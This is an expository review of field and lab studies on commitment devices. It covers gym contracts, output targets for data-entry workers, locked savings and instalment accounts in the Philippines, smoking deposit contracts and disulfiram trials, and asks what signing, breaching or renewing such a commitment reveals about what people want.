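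According to the model, members who signed the 8-, 12- and 16-visit contracts lost an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 respectively. These losses are measured by the preferences people have when they plan ahead, the standard that usually favours commitment most. About 35 per cent of the people who took a contract missed the target, and the payments they forfeited more than account for the loss from the 12-visit contract. If those payments count as a gain to whoever receives them, offering the contract produces a small overall benefit, averaging $1.21 per member. A subsidy of $1.90 a visit would raise attendance by the same amount and produce a benefit of $4.39.

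Carrera and colleagues' estimates come from one gym, and they do not claim that all commitment contracts are like this. They think that contracts with other terms might do better and that larger stakes might lead people to choose more carefully. They also point out that measures of self-control are imprecise, so a real link between present bias and acceptance could look weaker than it is. In their view, acceptance may still be useful as one imperfect measure of self-awareness. Their findings are strong evidence against inferring a person's present bias from acceptance alone, but they do not show that acceptance is uninformative.

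### When the people who lapse are the ones who sign

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, found a clearer link among students doing tedious computer work at Berkeley. They recruited 102 people and based their main results on 80 who completed all seven weeks. Participants copied rows of blurry Greek letters and cleared lines in Tetris. They received $100 in the last week if they had done all the required work, so their choices affected only the timing of the work. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. On average, they assigned 26.6 tasks to the second week when choosing a week ahead, and 24.1 when choosing that week. The computer then picked one division to carry out, usually from the later set.

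Before the next round, participants could choose whether the computer would favour their advance plans or their later revisions. Favouring the advance plans gave them a 90 per cent chance of counting instead of 10 per cent. When the choice was free, 47 of the 80 participants favoured their advance plans. These 47 had cut an average of 3.6 tasks from the imminent week in the first round, while the others had cut only 0.9. So whether people accept even a free commitment can indicate whether they tend to revise their plans. But the Berkeley students had an advantage over the gym members, because they had already done the work and revised their own plans before being offered a restriction.

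When choosing commitment, which favoured the advance plan, meant forgoing 25 cents, 91 per cent chose flexibility. When flexibility meant forgoing 25 cents, 90 per cent chose commitment. Hardly anyone felt strongly either way, but very little was at stake. For a typical person who committed, the change in odds would move about three tasks of less than a minute each from one week to another. Refusing to pay 25 cents for that doesn't show that a person would refuse to pay for help with a serious problem.

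The link also depended on how the researchers measured present bias. A continuous estimate from each person's work choices predicted who would commit, but simply classifying people as present-biased or not did not, nor did estimates from choices about money. Reddinger (2025) suggests one reason such measures are imprecise. Workers in that study divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and showed far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. Many experiments, including the one at Berkeley, carry out only one choice picked at random, which makes the consequence of each choice uncertain, so they may understate present bias.

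In an experiment on real work, Zachary Breig, Matthew Gibson and Jeffrey Shrader rejected the idea that present bias is the only reason people revise their plans, and found evidence of optimism. Someone may put off today's work because he expects next week to be easier. He doesn't feel he is giving in to temptation, so he has no reason to want a restriction. This may help explain why many people who repeatedly fall behind decline commitment devices.

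### Learning what a contract is worth

*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports an experiment with workers who typed data for a firm in Mysore, India, and earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered accurately. On randomly chosen days, they could set themselves a target. Workers who reached it earned the usual rate, and those who missed it earned half that rate on everything they had typed that day. Anyone could avoid the risk by choosing a target of zero. The main sample covers 102 workers over eight months, so they had time to find out whether the restriction suited them.

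Workers set a positive target 36 per cent of the time when they were present to choose. Setting one raised output by about 6 per cent, roughly as much as an 18 per cent pay rise would have. The targets were moderate, and workers missed them only 2.6 per cent of the time, but missing one cost them nearly half a day's average earnings.

Kaur and colleagues measured self-control separately by paying workers weekly and randomly assigning them to different paydays. Output was about 8 per cent higher at the end of the pay week than at the beginning. A worker who discounted the future at a constant rate would need a rate of about 4 per cent a day to behave this way, which compounds to an implausible annual rate. The researchers therefore took a large payday effect as a sign that a worker's preferences were inconsistent over time. Workers whose output rose more than average towards payday were about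 14 percentage points more likely to choose a target, and having the option to choose one raised their output considerably more than it raised other workers' output.

This link grew over time. Early on, many workers tried the contracts, whatever their payday pattern. After two months, those with large payday effects were 20 percentage points more likely than the others to choose a target. The payday effects did not change with experience, so workers seem to have been learning whether targets were useful to them. Their responses to missed targets support this. After a miss, workers with small payday effects became 12 percentage points less likely to choose a target again, while those with large payday effects showed no such drop on average.

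Pressure from the employer could explain some of the demand, since a worker might set a target to look keen, but it does not easily explain why demand came to depend more and more on a worker's payday pattern. Workers were about as likely to choose a target on the morning of the work as on the evening before. This counts against the simple theory of present bias, under which the evening choice should have been more far-sighted. Kaur and colleagues suggest that by morning workers knew more about the office's unreliable network and their own commute, which made a target less risky. When there was little uncertainty about these things, workers chose targets more often the evening before.

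Experience may not always lead people with inconsistent choices to accept restrictions. Carrera and colleagues cite a field experiment on food choice by Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger (2019), set in a "food desert", an area where healthy food is hard to buy. A third of participants accepted a restriction on changing their food choices later, but those whose choices were inconsistent over time were less likely to accept it. Anett John also found a negative association between inconsistency and acceptance in a savings study. Partial naivety would explain both results, because the people who change their minds most may least expect to. In such a setting, an observer who treated acceptance as a sign of inconsistency would often misidentify who is inconsistent.

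### Paying to avoid a temptation

Frank Schilbach's 2019 experiment with drivers in India is the best evidence here that people will pay for restraint. According to Carrera and colleagues, he offered drivers a choice between unconditional money and the same amount only if they stayed sober, and between 31 and 55 per cent took the conditional money, depending on the version of the offer. Some drivers also gave up money to get the incentive. Demand had collapsed at a small price at Berkeley, but it did not among the drivers. They made the choice repeatedly, and it concerned a drinking habit, which matters more than a few minutes of Tetris. Someone might accept a free offer out of politeness, but that explanation is less convincing when accepting costs him part of his income.

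In an experiment with 120 people, Séverine Toussaert (2018) tested whether people would pay to avoid a temptation they expected to resist. As Dean describes the design, participants had to watch a number on a screen for up to an hour and report it when prompted, earning $2 for each correct answer. They could be tempted to give up payment for one of the five prompts in order to read another participant's account of an incredible event in their life. Before the task began, participants ranked three situations: having no access to the story, being free to read it or not, and having to take the story along with the lower pay. They were more likely to get a situation if they ranked it higher.

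Forty-three people, or 36 per cent, put no access first, the free choice second and the story last. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory predicts this order for someone who can resist a temptation but finds resisting tiring, and only about 8 per cent would give it by chance. Toussaert then asked what people would pay to replace a lower-ranked situation with a higher one. When she took their answers into account, the group fell to 28 people, or 23 per cent, so the rankings alone had overstated its size by about half. Many of the others were unwilling to pay anything to lose access to a story they did not expect to read.

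The 28 wanted the restriction even though none of them expected to read the story if they had the choice. If some gamblers are like them, an observer who assumes that everyone who accepts a ban expects to gamble without it will overestimate how much those gamblers would have gambled.

Valuation errors do not create demand for commitment in every experiment. Dean and McNeill asked 124 people to choose among contracts for doing simple sums. One contract paid for 20 sums, another paid more for 50, and a flexible one offered both options. Only 6 per cent of participants preferred to give up flexibility, compared with the 16 per cent expected if everyone had chosen at random. Another 35 per cent strictly preferred to keep it. People who valued an extra option were more likely to use it. Errors seem to matter less when people can easily work out what an offer is worth, which may be why these participants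 did much better than the gym members.

### Which signatures deserve more weight

In the studies that Carrera and colleagues collected, an average of 47 per cent of people accepted penalty contracts when the researchers had put up the money, compared with 22 per cent when people risked their own. The studies differ in many other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure how many people accept only because they have nothing to lose. Still, only 17 of the 33 studies mentioned problems such as confusion or pressure from the experimenter, so some of the high acceptance rates probably overstate how many people want restraint.

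A price that a person pays even if he succeeds is more reliable evidence of how much restraint matters to him than a large penalty he would pay only if he failed. Someone sure of reaching his target expects never to pay the penalty, so the contract looks free to him however large the sum. This may be why the gym members who overestimated themselves were keen to sign. But a driver who gives up money for a sobriety incentive loses that money even if he stays sober, so he must think the incentive is worth something.

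Repeatedly choosing a restriction is stronger evidence when the person has experienced it and was free to drop it. The Indian typists who kept setting targets had worked both with targets and under the ordinary contract, and knew what a missed target cost. Giving people information about their own past behaviour also helps, although, as in the gym experiment, it can lead them to refuse a contract while wanting more help.

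Unlike the gym members, the British gambler who registered with GAMSTOP sought out his ban. A habit of saying yes to researchers cannot explain that, although pressure from his wife might. But registration was free, and he had never lived through a five-year ban, so he could easily have misjudged what it would be like. If he let the ban end, spent some months able to gamble, and then registered again, that would be much stronger evidence that he wanted the restriction.

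## Field trials of locked savings accounts and forfeit contracts

Signing up for a commitment device shows what someone wanted that day, so economists have followed savers and smokers for months or years afterwards to see what they did. Several of these trials took place in the Philippines, where rural banks agreed to offer accounts that restricted customers and paid them nothing extra. People who receive such offers do better on average, but in most of the trials, more than half of those who sign up don't follow through.

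### A lock that half the savers hardly used

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested the account that Bryan and colleagues describe. It stayed locked until a chosen date or until savings reached a target sum, except in an emergency such as a hospital stay, and it paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account. The bank offered it to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among everyone assigned to receive the offer, including those who declined, than in a control group. The difference was 81 per cent of what clients had held before.

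Half of the 202 savers deposited nothing after the opening 100 pesos. Of the 62 who had chosen a target sum, only 6 reached it within the year. A target sum is the stricter commitment, because the money stays in the bank until the saver deposits the rest. A minority of savers therefore produced most of the average gain.

Some of the gain may also have come from the sales visit. Another group of clients received the same visit and set the same kind of goals, but heard nothing about a locked account. Clients in the offer group saved only 288 pesos more than this group, a difference that chance could easily explain. But they were 6 percentage points more likely to have raised their savings by at least a fifth, so the lock probably had some effect beyond that of the encouragement.

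Within the year, 110 of the date-locked accounts matured, and their owners were free to withdraw, but the money stayed in 109 of them. All six clients who had reached a target sum put their money into a new locked account, although some could have earned more interest elsewhere. These decisions may reflect a repeated, informed choice of restraint, but half of all the accounts held only the opening deposit, and someone who leaves 100 pesos in a bank may simply have forgotten about it. *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006), a follow-up of the same trial, reports that the average gain had shrunk to 33 per cent after two and a half years and was no longer statistically significant.

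### Instalments and a fine

The locked account prevented withdrawals but did not require deposits. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) tested an account that did, at another Philippine bank. The 913 participants, nearly all women, managed their household's budget and had a large expense coming up, such as school fees. Bank marketers helped them draw up savings plans and gave them ordinary accounts containing 100 pesos. A typical plan was to save 150 pesos a week for about four months and reach 2,400 pesos, slightly more than a typical household earned in a week.

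The marketers then offered a locked account like the earlier one to a random quarter of the sample, and an account with binding instalments to a random half. If a client fell three instalments behind, the bank closed her account, deducted a fine that went to charity, and returned the rest. She chose the fine when she signed, with a minimum of 150 pesos, or 250 for larger goals.

Of the people who received each offer, 42 per cent took the lock and 27 per cent took the instalment account. By the dates the savers had set themselves, offering instalments had raised average savings by 429 pesos and offering a lock had raised them by 148. The control group had saved an average of 27 pesos. An earlier version of the paper, John (2015), put the gain from instalments at 585 pesos, more than a third higher, because it included two savers with very large balances, out of several hundred people, whom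 John later excluded.

Of the 114 people who opened an instalment account, 51 completed their plan and 63 (55 per cent) defaulted. Of the defaulters, 35 never made a second deposit, only 10 lasted beyond five instalments, and 31 lost everything they had put in. Four in five clients had chosen the smallest fine the bank allowed. Another 45 people signed the contract but did not produce the opening deposit when the marketer came back for it a week later. John does not count them as clients, but if they are included, only about a third of the people who signed completed their plan.

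Still, 51 completed plans is impressive, given that only one of the 582 people with just an ordinary account reached her target. Keen savers may have been more likely to sign, but the control group should have included its share of them too, and almost none reached their target through the account. Even so, 41 per cent of the control group had bought what they were saving for by the end of the study, mostly by other means. Offering instalments raised that share by 12 percentage points. Offering a lock raised it by about as much, but many of the buyers in that group had borrowed the money.

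John calculates that the 51 people who finished could have covered everybody's fines for 223 pesos each, about 8 per cent of their savings goal. The account may therefore have done more good than harm in total, but those who paid the fines did not benefit.

### Weak fines, bad luck or trouble at home

John thinks many of the defaulters were partially naive and chose a penalty too weak for them. To test this, she measured present bias before the offer by asking people to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. She measured their awareness of temptation by asking how they would ideally spread ten free restaurant dinners over two years and how they would be tempted to spread them.

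Among people whose money choices showed present bias, those who reported little temptation were more likely to sign and then default. Those who reported strong temptation tended not to sign, and set larger fines if they did. Partial naivety would produce this pattern. But only about 14 of the defaulters (22 per cent) showed present bias on this measure, compared with 17 per cent of the whole sample. John suspects that the measure misses many cases, because more than a third of the sample always chose the earlier payment, which hides any preference reversal. If she is right, her explanation is still untested for most of the people who defaulted.

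Bad luck can't explain most of the defaults. People reported emergencies, such as illness or a lost job, at a rate of about 2.8 per cent a week, so about 3 of the 114 clients would have had one in the week after opening the account, but 35 stopped at that point. Differences in luck between households don't explain the gap either, because even the unluckiest person in the survey reported fewer than one emergency every five weeks. When a tropical storm hit the region in December, 41 of the 63 accounts had already failed.

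John also argues that if shocks were to blame, defaults would have come at a steady rate instead of clustering at the start. This argument is weaker, because the fine stayed the same while the number of remaining instalments fell. A child's illness might therefore lead a saver to default in week two but not in week fourteen, when the school fees were nearly paid. Emergencies did make default more likely among those who signed, so bad luck probably caused some of the defaults.

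Optimism about income is no better an explanation. People overestimated what they would earn over the following six months, and those who signed overestimated it more than those who declined, so some may have committed to plans they could not afford. But the defaulters had been no more optimistic than those who finished, and optimism alone does not give anyone a reason to want a fine.

Household conflict is a stronger rival explanation. Signers with little say over household decisions were more likely to default, but having little say did not affect who signed or how large a fine they chose. John infers that the conflict took them by surprise. A woman may have misjudged her family rather than her own self-control, learning only after she opened the account that taking 150 pesos a week out of the family budget would start an argument. The sample of about a hundred signers is too small to show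 how many defaults each explanation accounts for.

### When the lock is there to keep relatives out

John's two accounts attracted different people. Her measures of present bias and temptation helped predict who would take the instalment account, but not who would take the locked account. People who faced strong claims on their cash from relatives, friends and neighbours were about 12 percentage points more likely to take the locked account, but no more likely to take the instalment account. This makes sense, because a client could break the instalment plan at any time by paying the fine, and a brother who needed a loan could press her to do it. With a locked account, she could truthfully tell him that she couldn't withdraw the money.

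Suppose a woman locks up her savings to keep them from her brother. She wants a new roof now and expects to want it just as much in March, when he asks for money, so her own wishes don't conflict. Her account reveals no meta-preference, and it isn't a commitment device under Bryan and colleagues' definition, because its purpose is strategic. Anyone who took it as a request for protection from her own spending would misunderstand her, and might restrict her when her brother isn't involved.

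Ashraf and colleagues found mixed evidence for this motive in their own trial. Women who gave present-biased answers to questions about money were 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account, which suggests a problem of self-control. Married women were no more likely to open one than single women, which is evidence against wives hiding money from their husbands. But most single women in the Philippines live with their extended families, who can ask for money too. In *Female Empowerment*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2010) later found that being offered the account increased women's power over household decisions, particularly among those who had started with little. Some of the women may well have foreseen this effect, but it doesn't prove why they opened accounts.

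Saving can rise a lot with hardly any restriction. In a trial in Kenya, Dupas and Robinson's *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (2013) found that just giving people a safe place to keep money raised their savings for health by 66 per cent. The Wilson Quarterly's *Are Lockboxes Key to Prosperity in the Developing World?* describes one version as a padlocked box whose owner kept the key and could take money out for any purpose. In an earlier draft, Dupas and Robinson attribute the effect to mental accounting, meaning that people treat money in the box as already set aside. They identify gifts and loans to others and unplanned spending on luxuries as the two main obstacles to saving.

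Dupas and Robinson found that reserving money for a particular use helped people save only when the use was emergencies, or when friends and relatives often asked them for money. They also found that reserving it for preventive care, such as buying a mosquito net, lowered savings on average because people could not use the money for anything else. A rise in savings after someone accepts a restricted account is therefore poor evidence that she needed the restriction, or that she needed it to control her own spending rather than to refuse requests from others.

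### Staking money on giving up cigarettes

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) studied a deposit account in the Philippines whose holders, all smokers, lost their whole balance if they failed a urine test. Protecting money from relatives is a less plausible motive for opening an account with that risk. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11 per cent) signed up. A bank employee visited most of them every week to collect deposits. After six months, the average account held about 550 pesos, roughly what its owner would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

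About two-thirds of the signers failed the test and lost their money. The failed accounts held an average of 277 pesos, while the successful ones held 1,080. Most of those who failed had stopped making deposits by the halfway point, at about the time they gave up trying to quit, and Giné and colleagues note that this limited their losses. Several clients who failed said they had at least spent less on cigarettes.

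Smokers who received the offer were about 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to pass the six-month test than the control group. A smoker could pass that test by abstaining for a few days, so the researchers gave a surprise test at twelve months, with no deposit at stake. The difference was still 3 to 6 points, compared with a pass rate of 9 to 15 per cent in the control group. The range depends on what one assumes about people who never took the test.

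Even the low end of that range seems too high. A gain of 3.5 points among 781 people would mean about 27 extra non-smokers, but only 21 of the signers passed the test at twelve months, and some of them would have quit anyway. The offer may have prompted some people who turned it down to quit, a possibility that Giné and colleagues raise. Chance may also have inflated the estimate, since its margin of error runs from about zero to 7 points. The contract probably helps some smokers quit, but the size of its effect is quite uncertain.

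Paying smokers to quit can also work. Giné and colleagues cite a workplace trial by Kevin Volpp and others (2009) that offered smokers $250 for passing a test at six months and $400 at twelve, and raised the long-term quit rate by about 6 percentage points. An earlier trial with smaller bonuses had only a short-lived effect. They also mention a direct comparison, in which four people risked deposits and four earned rewards, that found no difference but was far too small to be conclusive. Accepting a reward is almost no evidence of a wish for restraint, because even a contented smoker has no reason to refuse the chance of $650. Risking one's own money is better evidence of what a person wants, though few people will do it.

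### How often people follow through

John collected follow-through rates from earlier studies of devices that offered no benefit beyond the restriction itself. The table shows some of these rates, along with results from her own trial.

| Device | What counts as following through | Signers who did |
|---|---|---|
| Savings locked until a target sum | reaching it within a year | 10% |
| Bets on losing weight | winning the bet | 20% |
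| Smoking deposits | passing the six-month test | 34% |
| Prepaid check-ups for high blood pressure | attending at least one | 34% |
| Promise to save a tax refund | saving it when it arrived | 43% |
| Savings instalments with a fine | completing the plan | 45% |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | keeping it | 63% |
| Payments that depend on staying sober | passing the alcohol test | 63% |
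| Output targets for typists | meeting the target | 97% |

Six of the nine rates are below half. They aren't strictly comparable, because attending one appointment is much easier than saving for a roof, and John warns against treating them as a measure of benefit. Someone who misses a target weight by a kilo loses the bet but has still lost weight. In a separate trial of business accounts by Dupas and Robinson, which John cites, Kenyan women offered an account with withdrawal fees invested 45 per cent more per day on average, although 43 per cent of them never made a deposit after opening it.

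The Indian typists are the main exception. Their modest targets covered a single day in a job they already knew. *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2022) suggests that they used the targets to hold themselves to a minimum and avoid going home early. Commitment devices may be better at protecting existing habits than at creating new ones. If so, a high failure rate partly reflects how ambitious the signers were, and is weaker evidence that they didn't mean it.

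### What a breach reveals

Someone who breaks a commitment may have changed her mind about the goal. She may also want it as much as ever but have chosen too weak a device, or an emergency may have left her unable to pay. The breach looks the same in each case, but her next step may differ. Once an emergency has passed, she has reason to start again. If the fine was too small, she might ask for a larger one. If she no longer wants the goal, she has no reason to do either.

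After the savings period, the bank in John's study let clients order the instalment account again. Ordering it committed no money but required a new plan and a lot of paperwork. About 65 per cent of those who had finished ordered it again, as did 29 per cent of those who had defaulted. The defaulters who came back had paid a fine, knew how the account worked and still wanted it, so their missed instalments are poor evidence that they preferred to spend the money.

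It is harder to tell why the other 71 per cent did not come back. Some may have stopped caring about the goal, and others may have learned that this account did not work for them. The second explanation fits the present-biased clients who reported little temptation. They were the most likely to have defaulted and among the least likely to order again, and John thinks they had learned something about themselves. Even among those who finished, a third did not order again, perhaps because they had already paid the school fees.

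Success can be just as ambiguous. Giné and colleagues interviewed three of their clients three years after the offer. One man had signed up because his wife had cancer and he wanted to save for her medicine. He passed the test and never went back to smoking, but he believed he would have stopped eventually without the account. A woman who worked in a go-go bar also passed and got her money back. The fear of losing her savings had helped her refuse the cigarettes that customers and colleagues kept offering. She started again some months after the contract ended, and by the time of the interview she was smoking about 20 a day. She wasn't sure she would sign another contract. She told the interviewer that she was tentatively planning to quit within the year, though her behaviour alone would suggest that she had tried not smoking and decided against it.

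## Clinical trials of disulfiram

A patient on disulfiram has to commit himself again with every dose, whereas a saver or smoker signs a commitment contract only once. The patient's record of doses taken and missed might therefore show how long he wanted to be restrained, which a signature can't show. But people also miss doses of medicines that don't restrain them, and some patients take disulfiram only because somebody is watching.

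### How the tablet deters drinking

The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, a toxic substance that an enzyme then clears. Disulfiram blocks the enzyme, so acetaldehyde builds up if the patient drinks, usually causing flushing, nausea or vomiting, and a racing heart. The chapter *Pharmacological interventions* in the UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Clinical guidelines for alcohol treatment* (2025) warns that the reaction can be dangerous, that even alcohol in food or cosmetics may cause it, and that the risk can last for up to 14 days after the last dose.

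Patients taking disulfiram may want a drink as much as ever. Schallenberg, Vogel‐Blaschka and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Disulfiram as Adjunct to Addiction‐Focused Treatment*, describe 45 severely dependent patients at a clinic in Dresden, 20 of whom reported craving alcohol during treatment. Those 20 did not differ significantly from the others in how long they stayed abstinent, although the sample was small and the clinic did not measure craving systematically.

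Naltrexone, another drug for alcohol dependence, reduces the desire to drink by making drinking less rewarding. Choosing it is therefore closer to asking for a different desire than choosing disulfiram, which adds an unpleasant consequence to acting on the desire one has. Even a request for naltrexone doesn't establish a meta-preference, since a patient may want weaker cravings only because he is losing his job over his drinking.

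### The Veterans Administration trial

The largest trial, published by Richard Fuller and colleagues in 1986, followed 605 alcohol-dependent men at US Veterans Administration medical centres for a year. The researchers gave 202 of them a full daily dose of 250 milligrams. Another 204 received 1 milligram, too little to cause a reaction. Men in both groups knew they were taking disulfiram but not how much. The remaining 199 received riboflavin, a vitamin, and knew they were not taking disulfiram. Men in all three groups took their doses without supervision.

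*Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues, 2014) reports that 18.8 per cent of the full-dose group abstained for the whole year, compared with 19.3 per cent of the other two groups combined. Among the men who drank, a cooperative subset reported significantly fewer drinking days on the full dose. This second result is weaker evidence because it leaves out the less cooperative drinkers, who may have fared differently.

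The researchers checked whether the men took their tablets by testing their urine for riboflavin, which all three treatments contained. Only about 20 per cent of the 577 men who completed the study met the researchers' standard for adherence. *Improving Medication Adherence in Alcohol Dependence* (Pettinati, 2006) gives separate abstinence rates for the men who met the standard and those who did not.

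| Daily treatment | Abstinent, among men who took it regularly | Abstinent, among men who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Disulfiram, 250 mg | 38% | 10% |
| Disulfiram, 1 mg | 50% | 9% |
| Vitamin only | 43% | 6% |

Overall, 43 per cent of the adherent men abstained, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. The gap was just as large among men who knew they were taking a vitamin, which would not make them ill if they drank, so it isn't good evidence that disulfiram works when people take it. Perhaps the men most determined to stop drinking were also the most willing to take tablets, or men who had started drinking again lost interest in both the tablets and the clinic.

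### Why blinded trials miss the effect

Skinner and colleagues pooled 22 randomised trials with 2,414 patients. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Disulfiram had an advantage over the control treatments of 0.70 in open-label trials, where patients knew what they were taking, and 0.01 in blinded trials.

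Disulfiram is supposed to work through fear, so its benefit can be real even if it appears only in open trials. With most drugs, that pattern would suggest that the benefit was imaginary. Suppose 20 per cent of patients would abstain unaided and 40 per cent would abstain if they thought a drink might make them ill. In a blinded trial, patients in both groups think they may be taking disulfiram, so 40 per cent of each group abstain and the drug appears useless. In an open trial, only the patients on disulfiram are afraid, so 40 per cent of them abstain, compared with 20 per cent of the other group. A blinded trial can therefore show whether the drug does anything beyond frightening people, and apparently it does not. Blinding is also hard to maintain, since patients can find out what they are taking by having a small drink.

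Bias could also produce this pattern. Patients who know they are on disulfiram may be more reluctant to admit drinking, and staff may expect more of them. *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism* (1992) describes a British trial that partly avoided this problem. Each of the 126 patients named someone to supervise their doses of either disulfiram or vitamin C, and an assessor who did not know which they were taking judged how much they drank. By the assessor's estimate, patients on disulfiram gained 100 abstinent days over six months and those on vitamin C gained 69. The assessor's expectations can't explain this difference, but patients could still have underreported their drinking.

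The size of the benefit remains uncertain. None of the 22 trials met more than four of six standard quality criteria, and six trials met none. Five of the twelve trials that fully supervised the doses came from De Sousa and colleagues in India, who reported success rates of 79 to 90 per cent on disulfiram and 42 to 56 per cent on other drugs. The pooled advantage was 0.43 in open-label trials that compared disulfiram with no disulfiram rather than with another drug. Fuller's trial also presents a difficulty for the theory. The men on the full dose knew they were taking disulfiram and the men on the vitamin knew they were not, yet their abstinence rates did not differ. Skinner and colleagues attribute this to poor adherence, which seems plausible because men who didn't take their tablets had no reaction to fear.

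Experts still disagree about how much weight to give the blinded trials. *Which interventions for alcohol use should be included*, a review of earlier reviews, found three that favoured disulfiram and two that found no effect, and rated the evidence very low in quality. *Supervised Disulfiram Should Be Considered First-line Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2024) argues that disulfiram's poor reputation comes from relying on blinded trials of what is partly a behavioural treatment. The British guidelines usually reserve disulfiram for people who want to abstain and for whom naltrexone and another drug, acamprosate, are unsuitable, but also allow it for patients who prefer it and understand the risks. In Germany, where the only manufacturer stopped selling it in 2011, doctors can still prescribe imported tablets off-label. *Patienten- und Qualitätsmerkmale bei der Behandlung mit Disulfiram*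 (Zimmermann, Plickert and colleagues, 2024) reports that the German guideline allows doctors to offer it when approved treatments have failed.

### What a missed tablet shows

Patients on disulfiram miss many doses. *Adherence Across FDA-Approved Medications for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2019) used the prescription records of 715 US veterans to estimate how often they had their medication available over six months. Those prescribed disulfiram had it on 41 per cent of days, and only 12 per cent of courses reached 80 per cent of days. Veterans prescribed naltrexone tablets, which don't make people ill if they drink, had them on only 50 per cent of days, and 23 per cent of their courses reached 80 per cent. The gap of 9 percentage points may partly reflect a reluctance to be bound, although doctors probably prescribe the two drugs to different people. Most of the missing days need some other explanation,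 such as forgetfulness, the trouble of collecting a prescription, or doubts about medication in general, so they are not good evidence that most of these veterans had stopped wanting to be sober or to be bound.

Some patients stop taking disulfiram because of its side effects, which doesn't mean they have changed their minds about alcohol. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 1,579 cases from 33 treatment centres, mostly German, and recorded 26 instances in which patients stopped because of side effects the researchers asked about, including body odour, fatigue, sexual problems and nerve damage. One woman developed hepatitis, probably from the drug, and needed a liver transplant. In Dresden, only 1 patient in 45 stopped because of side effects. These figures may be too low for patients in general, because people who tolerate the drug badly tend to leave before they become long-term patients.

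Other patients seem to stop taking disulfiram so that they can drink. Eight of the Dresden patients never drank during treatment. Twenty relapsed after taking themselves off the drug, and the others relapsed after a stressful event or for no reason the clinic could identify. Zimmermann and colleagues recorded 241 occasions on which patients drank, 16 per cent of them without a reaction, and suggest that some of the patients who had no reaction had deliberately stopped the tablets a few days earlier. Others may not convert enough of the drug into its active form, in which case the reaction they had agreed to risk was weaker than they knew.

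The waiting period makes planned drinking different from giving in to an impulse. Suppose a man values an evening's drinking as the present-biased gambler valued the casino, at 1 on the evening itself but −3 at any earlier date. Without disulfiram, he drinks. If he has to stop the tablets a week ahead, he decides at a time when he would rather stay sober, so present bias gives him no reason to stop them in order to drink.

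A patient may also stop taking disulfiram because he is overconfident. If taking today's tablet is a nuisance and he is sure he will stay sober next week without it, he skips it. The next week, with no disulfiram to deter him, he drinks. His missed tablets are then evidence of overconfidence, and he may still want to be sober as much as he did when treatment began.

If a man stops taking his tablets so that he can have a particular drink a week later, that is better evidence that he wants to drink than if he walks into a bar on impulse. He may even be following his own plan. The Dresden clinic gave disulfiram to two patients for whom complete abstinence was not feasible, to reduce the harm from their drinking. For people who want to drink rarely and never on impulse, a drug that makes them wait several days before drinking could be close to ideal. But a craving can also last for days, so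 the man's wait doesn't prove that he approves of the drink.

Patients' behaviour after a lapse is more informative. About a quarter of the Dresden patients who lapsed dropped out at their first lapse. The others stayed in the programme for another 22 months on average. They knew by then what the drug was like and could have left, so their return to supervised doses is good evidence that they still wanted help to stay sober. It is unclear how far this generalises, because these patients were unusually motivated and had often tried other treatments first.

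### When someone else enforces the dose

A patient can make it harder to skip a dose by having someone watch him take it. Skinner and colleagues found that disulfiram had an effect size of 0.82 in supervised open-label trials and 0.26 in unsupervised ones, and the latter could be due to chance. Regular contact with a supportive person might help in itself, but disulfiram also did better in eight of the ten trials that supervised both groups.

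If a man asks his wife to watch him take his tablet each morning, he has recognised that he could otherwise skip it and has acted to prevent that. His request is better evidence that he foresees a lapse than the prescription alone. If she insists on watching, his taking the tablets may mainly show that he wants to avoid an argument. Unlike a psychiatric self-binding directive, in which a patient authorises treatment despite his own later objections, supervised disulfiram leaves him free to refuse, though refusing has consequences that the supervisor may decide.

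Clinics can also change how often a patient has to decide. The Dresden patients could take larger doses under supervision three times a week instead of a tablet every day. Schallenberg and colleagues think this helped because patients had to choose abstinence less often. Someone who counted each dose as a choice to be sober would count 156 choices a year for a patient who never missed a dose on this schedule and 365 for one who never missed a daily tablet, even if both wanted equally to be sober.

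Patients can lose a great deal by refusing disulfiram. *Alcoholism Among Methadone Patients* describes an experiment with people who were dependent on both alcohol and opioids. Some could have their methadone, a substitute for heroin, only if they took disulfiram first, while others were given disulfiram but could have methadone without taking it. The treatment effectively stopped patients' drinking only while they had to take disulfiram to get methadone. This shows how much they wanted methadone, but very little about whether they wanted to be sober. The Indian drivers are the opposite case, because they chose to give up money for an incentive to stay sober.

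Courts have a similar effect. *Adherence to court-ordered disulfiram at fifteen months* (Martin, Clapp and colleagues, 2004) compared 17 patients whom a court had ordered to take disulfiram under supervision with 19 who took it voluntarily. The court-ordered patients completed 61 per cent of their clinic visits and the volunteers 18 per cent. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to anything except the court's pressure, so adherence alone would be a misleading measure of how much each group wanted sobriety. An employer who makes treatment a condition of keeping a job can distort the evidence in the same way, and a clinic's attendance records may not include this condition.

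Court orders probably do not explain most of the adherence figures for US veterans. *Use of court-ordered supervised disulfiram therapy at DVA medical centers* (2005) surveyed veterans' clinics across the country by telephone, and 95 per cent reported that they never or rarely used court-ordered disulfiram. Pressure from partners and employers is harder to measure, and none of these studies separates it from the patient's own wishes.

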